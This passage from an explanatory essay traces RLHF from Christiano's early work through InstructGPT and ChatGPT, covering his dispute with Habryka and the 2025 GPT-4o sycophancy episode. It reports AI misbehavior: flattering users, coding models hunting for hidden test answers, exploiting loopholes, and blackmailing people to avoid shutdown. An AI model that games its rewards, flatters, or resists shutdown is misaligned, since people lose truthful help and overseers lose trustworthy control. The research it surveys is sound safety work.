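The comparison with other groups strengthens his case. If a summarizer from Darmstadt counts as language research and a similar one from OpenAI counts as alignment research, the label depends more on the team than on the technique. And if "alignment" means behaving as the user intends, almost any improvement that customers notice will count, so a researcher could spend years improving a product without having to ask whether the work reduced the danger from more powerful systems.

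Christiano set a stricter standard in *AI alignment topics*, an undated note on research he wanted to fund. He asked for work that "advances AI alignment more than it advances AI in general". A technique can make today's models behave better and still fail this test if it does more to advance AI in general.

Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF eventually, and he disputed how much of ChatGPT's success was due to it. He also defended working on useful problems. He argued that researchers need to solve the basic version of a problem before they can study harder versions, and that few people will listen to a warning about how RLHF might fail if nobody has built it. He thought a field that avoided everything useful might end up avoiding engineering altogether, and would then struggle to put its ideas into practice.

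His statements about money are harder to reconcile. In 2020 he told job applicants that GPT-3's misalignment mattered to OpenAI's bottom line, and in 2023 he wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". Both can be true if developers could have fixed most of the misalignment in other ways, and he did say that training on good examples works nearly as well. But the job advertisement shows that by late 2020 he knew the team's success would have commercial value and used this to attract applicants.

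The critical explanation doesn't account for the label's origin, because the researchers were calling their work safety research three years before OpenAI had a product to improve, when there was nothing commercial to justify. It is more convincing for the period after June 2020, when the same project could serve both the company and AI safety, so members of the team seldom had to choose between them. The label could have made the drawbacks of this easier to overlook, even if everyone who used it was sincere.

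### When better RLHF counts as alignment

In 2023, while defending his early work, Christiano warned that improving or studying RLHF is not automatically "alignment" and may not be good on balance. He wanted people to reject the "vague association" between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment. Instead, he thought researchers should be able to explain how a project helps with an important kind of failure.

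He listed work that he thought would qualify. Researchers could train AI systems to give correct answers where people can't easily check them and no other feedback is available. They could look for cases where a model seems to have information that it withholds from users, or can identify what users want but does something else. They could produce small examples of dangerous behavior in the laboratory, such as a system that behaves well until it has a chance to take control of its own reward. He also included ordinary failures, such as obvious untruths, if researchers could clearly identify them as alignment problems.

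By this standard, whether a mistake in a summary counts as an alignment problem depends on its cause. If a model confuses two people because it is too weak to follow a complicated post, a more capable model would probably fix the problem. Making the model more capable won't help if it can already tell them apart but writes the false version because labelers prefer it.

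## How the method reached products, and the dispute over its effect

Christiano recalls that the 2020 work on summaries refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some of his team then began applying it to the models OpenAI sold. Ryan Lowe came to lead this effort, which became a separate team. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and later worked at the Alignment Research Center. Leike, who had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, took over Christiano's old team. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start a competitor, Anthropic.

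The production work led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers of OpenAI's API. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine outputs gives 36 comparisons. The rest followed the 2020 recipe, with a reward model, PPO and a KL penalty. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. This result had commercial value because small models cost much less to run.

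In 2022, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* described RLHF as "our main technique for aligning our deployed language models today". That November the company released ChatGPT, which it had also trained with RLHF. Christiano believed that John Schulman, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, led the team behind it. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, and they couldn't recall a consumer internet application that had grown faster.

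### The argument between Christiano and Habryka

Christiano published a defense of his work on RLHF in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. He argued that researchers must solve the basic version of a problem first, and that later plans such as debate and recursive reward modeling use the same components as RLHF. Habryka challenged the defense in the comments.

He also thought the work had given safety researchers practice in turning ideas into working systems. He thought it had helped researchers choose what to study, too, because much of the older alignment research was necessary only if human feedback was too expensive to train on. He complained that Yudkowsky often dismissed plans as too complicated to work, including some not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters.

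Christiano conceded that one argument against the work's importance was fairly compelling. Because most of the follow-up research didn't work well even on GPT-3, safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to build RLHF and meanwhile studied approaches that suit smaller models. He had expected debate and splitting tasks to give interesting results with Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but they needed models about a hundred times larger.

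Habryka thought ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion of extra investment would have, mainly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He said RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that the underlying models had also become much more capable since GPT-3.

### Would good examples have been enough?

Christiano thought the public's reaction would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT only by supervised fine-tuning on good dialogs. OpenAI had built ChatGPT for conversation with the public, and its API for software developers. ChatGPT was also easy to try, and most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved.

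Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained the first by supervised fine-tuning and the second with PPO and a reward model. The second came out a few days before ChatGPT, and in the side-by-side comparisons Christiano had seen, it was only modestly better than the first. One reader remembered a larger difference, because text-davinci-002 had done poorly in several small Turing tests, while ChatGPT seemed much better at dialogue on the day it came out. But ChatGPT could apparently also take in more of a conversation at once, and OpenAI may have trained the two davinci models on different data.

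This comparison also can't show how much human feedback contributed overall, because the supervised model had learned partly from outputs that human reviewers rated highest. At most, the comparison shows what the reward model and PPO added.

The InstructGPT experiments are a better test because the same team trained both kinds of model from GPT-3. Labelers liked GPT-3 more when its prompt included a few examples of good answers. They liked the supervised model better still, and the RLHF model most. Ouyang and colleagues found that adding examples to GPT-3's prompt reduced InstructGPT's win rate against it from 85% to 71%. So RLHF helped, but simpler methods could have produced part of the improvement. Some of the RLHF model's lead may also come from extra human data, as in the 2020 experiment.

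Average quality may matter less to a company than the worst things its chatbot writes. Habryka argued that earlier chatbots had failed largely because they made controversial statements, and that supervised training gave developers less control over such statements. As evidence, he cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which turned hostile towards some users in February 2023. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka wrote, the next best method after RLHF had produced a product that wasn't economically viable.

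Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained Bing's chatbot badly. It kept repeating itself, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, even though their developers hadn't used RLHF either. Gwern pointed out that the chatbot also differed in being able to search the web, and that some users were deliberately planting text for it to find.

The Bing case is weak evidence because it rests on a guess about how one company trained one model. The other comparisons suggest that OpenAI could have released a popular chatbot without RLHF, but it would have been somewhat worse and perhaps riskier for the company. RLHF was therefore more important than Christiano suggested, but far from the only real difference from GPT-3.

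### Was anyone else about to build it?

Christiano gave Schulman as an example of someone who would have applied RLHF to language models anyway. Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and in Christiano's view he would have built RLHF or something equally good.

Habryka didn't find this convincing, because Schulman also cared about safety and worked at the same company. He wanted to see an RLHF team at an organization with no connection to Christiano's. He said no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set one up in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was almost two and a half years, which strengthens his point. He left out Anthropic because many of its employees had come from OpenAI.

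The work of Böhm's and Jaques's groups partly supports Christiano, since both groups thought of the idea without OpenAI's safety team. But neither built a general assistant, and the large companies that could have built one were slow to try. According to Hao, Google's leaders declined to pool the company's computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them.

Another reader argued that if RLHF was bound to happen, Christiano's work must have made no difference. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that by the reader's logic, scaling up language models would also have made no difference. He thought an early start on RLHF had let researchers move on to the next problem earlier, and had given developers a method with a reward they could change, which was cleaner than the tricks they might otherwise have used.

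This reply applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If RLHF arrived a year early, that gave safety researchers an extra year to study it and companies an extra year to sell products that used it.

### How much time was lost

Habryka supported his $10 billion estimate with rough arithmetic. He put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that this total might vary by about 50% from year to year, and that half of the variation depended on the success of products. Product success would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT would have to be responsible for 8% to 20% of that to reach $10 billion.

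Christiano had first called the estimate unreasonable. If ChatGPT deserved that much credit, he argued, then GPT-4, Google's decisions, better chips and everything else would together explain far more than the whole. He later corrected himself on the mathematics. When independent causes combine, their squared effects add up. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred separate causes can each move it by $10 billion, because

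$$100 \times 10^2 = 100^2$$

Once he saw how broadly Habryka was counting, Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised investment by 2% to 5%. They still disagreed about how much sooner this would bring AGI:

| Cause | Whose guess | Time by which it brought AGI closer |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
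| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks |

All of these figures are guesses, and Christiano called the estimate for his own work a wild guess. He thought he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, and 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. Habryka's figure is higher because he thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and because he saw a small chance that the race between companies would have much larger effects.

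The ChatGPT rows show the estimated effect of the whole release. Habryka credited at least half of that effect to RLHF. RLHF's share would then be at least four to eight weeks by his estimate of the total, and at least half a week to two weeks by Christiano's.

Christiano also thought delaying AI in this way would achieve little. Without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, then invested more abruptly once they saw what the models could do, which would cancel most of the delay. He compared keeping AI bad at following instructions to opposing a simpler tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters turn against them. He also expected most useful safety work to happen when AI systems are close to being dangerous, so losing a week in 2018 did little harm. Habryka was more worried about ChatGPT's effect on competition. With Google and Microsoft racing, he expected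 regulation to be harder to pass and the leading companies to be less careful.

Christiano thought the case against safety researchers helping to train language models was stronger than the case against RLHF. But the two are hard to separate, because Amodei's team scaled up GPT-2 partly to have a model that could learn from human feedback. Some of the downsides of scaling therefore count against RLHF too.

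### Hiding problems, and solving the wrong ones

Other critics worried that RLHF hides problems. It trains a model to avoid outputs that look bad to people, but some harmful outputs look fine. Developers may then feel safe and stop looking for a deeper solution.

Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to study the underlying problems. They can also deliberately train a model with weak judges and have stronger judges check the results, which produces realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers. He doubted that leaving the obvious faults in place would push companies towards deeper solutions, since they could hide most of those faults in other ways. He seems right about companies, but his argument doesn't cover the user who trusts a model because its obvious faults are gone.

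On another forum, a commenter suggested that safety researchers should have left RLHF to product teams. The commenter reasoned that companies will obviously train AI to do what they want, and that people worry about AI risk because they think this won't be enough. On this view, safety researchers should work on the problems that human feedback doesn't solve. The commenter was not sure the argument was right and asked for other views.

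The person who replied agreed with it as a rule of thumb, but noted that safety researchers sometimes use RLHF in ways that product teams probably wouldn't. Redwood Research, for example, had tried to make a reward model's error rate extremely low. The same person considered it progress if everyone now assumed that companies would use human feedback, since a decade earlier people had despaired of ever writing human values into a reward function.

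The objection is stronger for the later work. In 2017 OpenAI had no product team to leave the problem to, but by the time of InstructGPT it had paying customers and a clear reason to do the work.

Christiano said the strongest objection would be that the whole approach can't work, since most of its benefits would then not be real. He didn't believe this, but he considered it an open question whether models would learn to behave well only while people could correct them. In a December 2022 discussion, he predicted that researchers would almost certainly be able to study reward hacking in the laboratory before it became catastrophic, and to measure whether their remedies worked.

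### The update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model pursues human approval, for example by exploiting quirks in the people who rate it instead of giving better answers. The updated model flattered people, reinforced their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

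OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave a longer account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

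Before the release, the update did well in most of OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction, which it later said was "the wrong call".

In Christiano's original proposal, an AI would act on the rating its operator would give after a few hours of thought. The thumbs-up button measured something quite different, because people usually press it a moment after reading an answer, and may well do so because the answer praised them. The 2019 summaries had a similar failure, which a few experts noticed and the ratings missed, but ChatGPT's failure occurred in a product with 500 million weekly users.

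OpenAI did not describe its main reward signal in detail, so the episode doesn't show that careful comparisons by trained labelers would have caused the same problem. People noticed the flattery within days, but they might have taken much longer to notice bad advice given in a neutral tone.

### How human preferences turn into sycophancy

A reward model can make a policy sycophantic even when it has learned people's preferences accurately. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to show when this happens.

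Suppose a user's question contains a mistake, and before RLHF the model agrees with it in a fraction $p$ of its answers. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees has a reward $\Delta$ higher than every answer that corrects the mistake. The fraction after training, $p'$, is then given by

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\, e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. If the model starts out agreeing 20% of the time and $\Delta$ is 0.3, training with $\beta = 0.3$ raises this to about 40%. With the weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, it rises to 83%. A small preference for agreement can thus become a strong habit. If the reward model prefers corrections, $\Delta$ is negative and the same training makes agreement rarer.

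To see how often real reward models score agreement higher, the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion or objection to factual questions. For each resulting prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

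On most of these prompts, the reward pushed the model towards the truth. But where raters prefer agreement, collecting more comparisons won't help, as with the simulated hand. Shapira and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. This needs a reliable way to detect such answers, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

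Sycophancy also has sources other than human comparisons. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from before, during and after the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. When the prompt included someone's claim about the answer, even the pretrained models shifted towards it, and they shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger.

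The pretrained models mostly kept a correct answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every later version abandoned correct answers more often. In the two families where the researchers could test the training stages separately, the increase had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Training on comparisons then made the problem worse in one family and better in the other.

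This supports Christiano's doubt that imitation is safer than RLHF, at least for this fault, but it doesn't fully rule out human feedback as a cause. Developers often take their example answers from existing models, as OpenAI says it does, so a supervised model may reproduce behavior that an earlier model learned from ratings. The tests also used multiple-choice questions, and most of the models were small by 2026 standards.

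### Reward hacking in 2026

Reward models also still make mistakes that a policy can exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to get a high score it didn't deserve. Guessing would pick the good answer 50% of the time, and the models' averages ranged from 67.5% to 84%. Every model did poorly on at least one kind of trick. When the trick was to remove an answer's expressions of doubt, one model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones on most of the tricks, so using a bigger reward model doesn't reliably fix the problem.

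Much of the reward hacking that worries developers now involves no human ratings. Companies train coding models on tasks from real software projects and reward them for passing tests. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading models hard coding problems in an environment that hid the answers. Nearly every model tried to find the answers instead of working them out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this during training, in environments where the answers were available.

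A comparison of two DeepSeek models suggests the same thing. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases on one test, while a version with additional reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The survey cautions that the comparison covers only one family of models, and that researchers shouldn't pool such rates across tests that measure different things.

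*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) evaluated language models in small grid worlds that Leike and colleagues had designed in 2017 to test the safety of reinforcement learning. Each world has a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Leading models got high rewards but did badly on the hidden measure, even without training on the task, and reinforcement learning didn't correct this.

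A test suite is a written reward, the kind that the 2017 researchers wanted to replace, so these results are not evidence against human feedback in particular. They support the claim in *Concrete Problems* that reward hacking has common causes in very different systems. They also confirm half of Christiano's 2022 prediction. Researchers can now study reward hacking in the laboratory, but they have no agreed way to measure whether they are reducing it.

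### What Leike says now

Leike, who worked on the 2017 experiments and now leads a team at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that he had been nervous enough in early 2025 to write an internal memo. Companies were using much more reinforcement learning, and some of the resulting models cheated on coding tests or deceived people. By the end of the year, he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been.

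He based this mainly on automated audits, in which one AI model tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a lot within six months, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. He said simple changes to the training data had been very effective. To stop behavior such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, his colleagues added some supervised examples, reinforcement learning prompts and artificial data for reward models, and he reported that such behavior fell to essentially zero.

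Leike has an interest in the success of Anthropic's models, and he called the audits "very imperfect". Gui's experiments, published ten months later, suggest that leading coding models still cheated on hard tasks. But if Leike's account is right, reward models and supervised examples have remained useful against faults much more serious than a bad summary, as Christiano had hoped.

Leike also wrote that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they could read and understand what their models produced. His team had spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight and had made little progress on tasks that are both difficult and hard to score, which are the tasks the three proposals of 2018 were meant for. Leike now hopes to build an AI researcher that is about as good as people at alignment research, and to have it work out how to supervise more capable systems. One reader objected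 that if one model does all the research, its copies will share the same blind spots and nobody independent will catch their mistakes.
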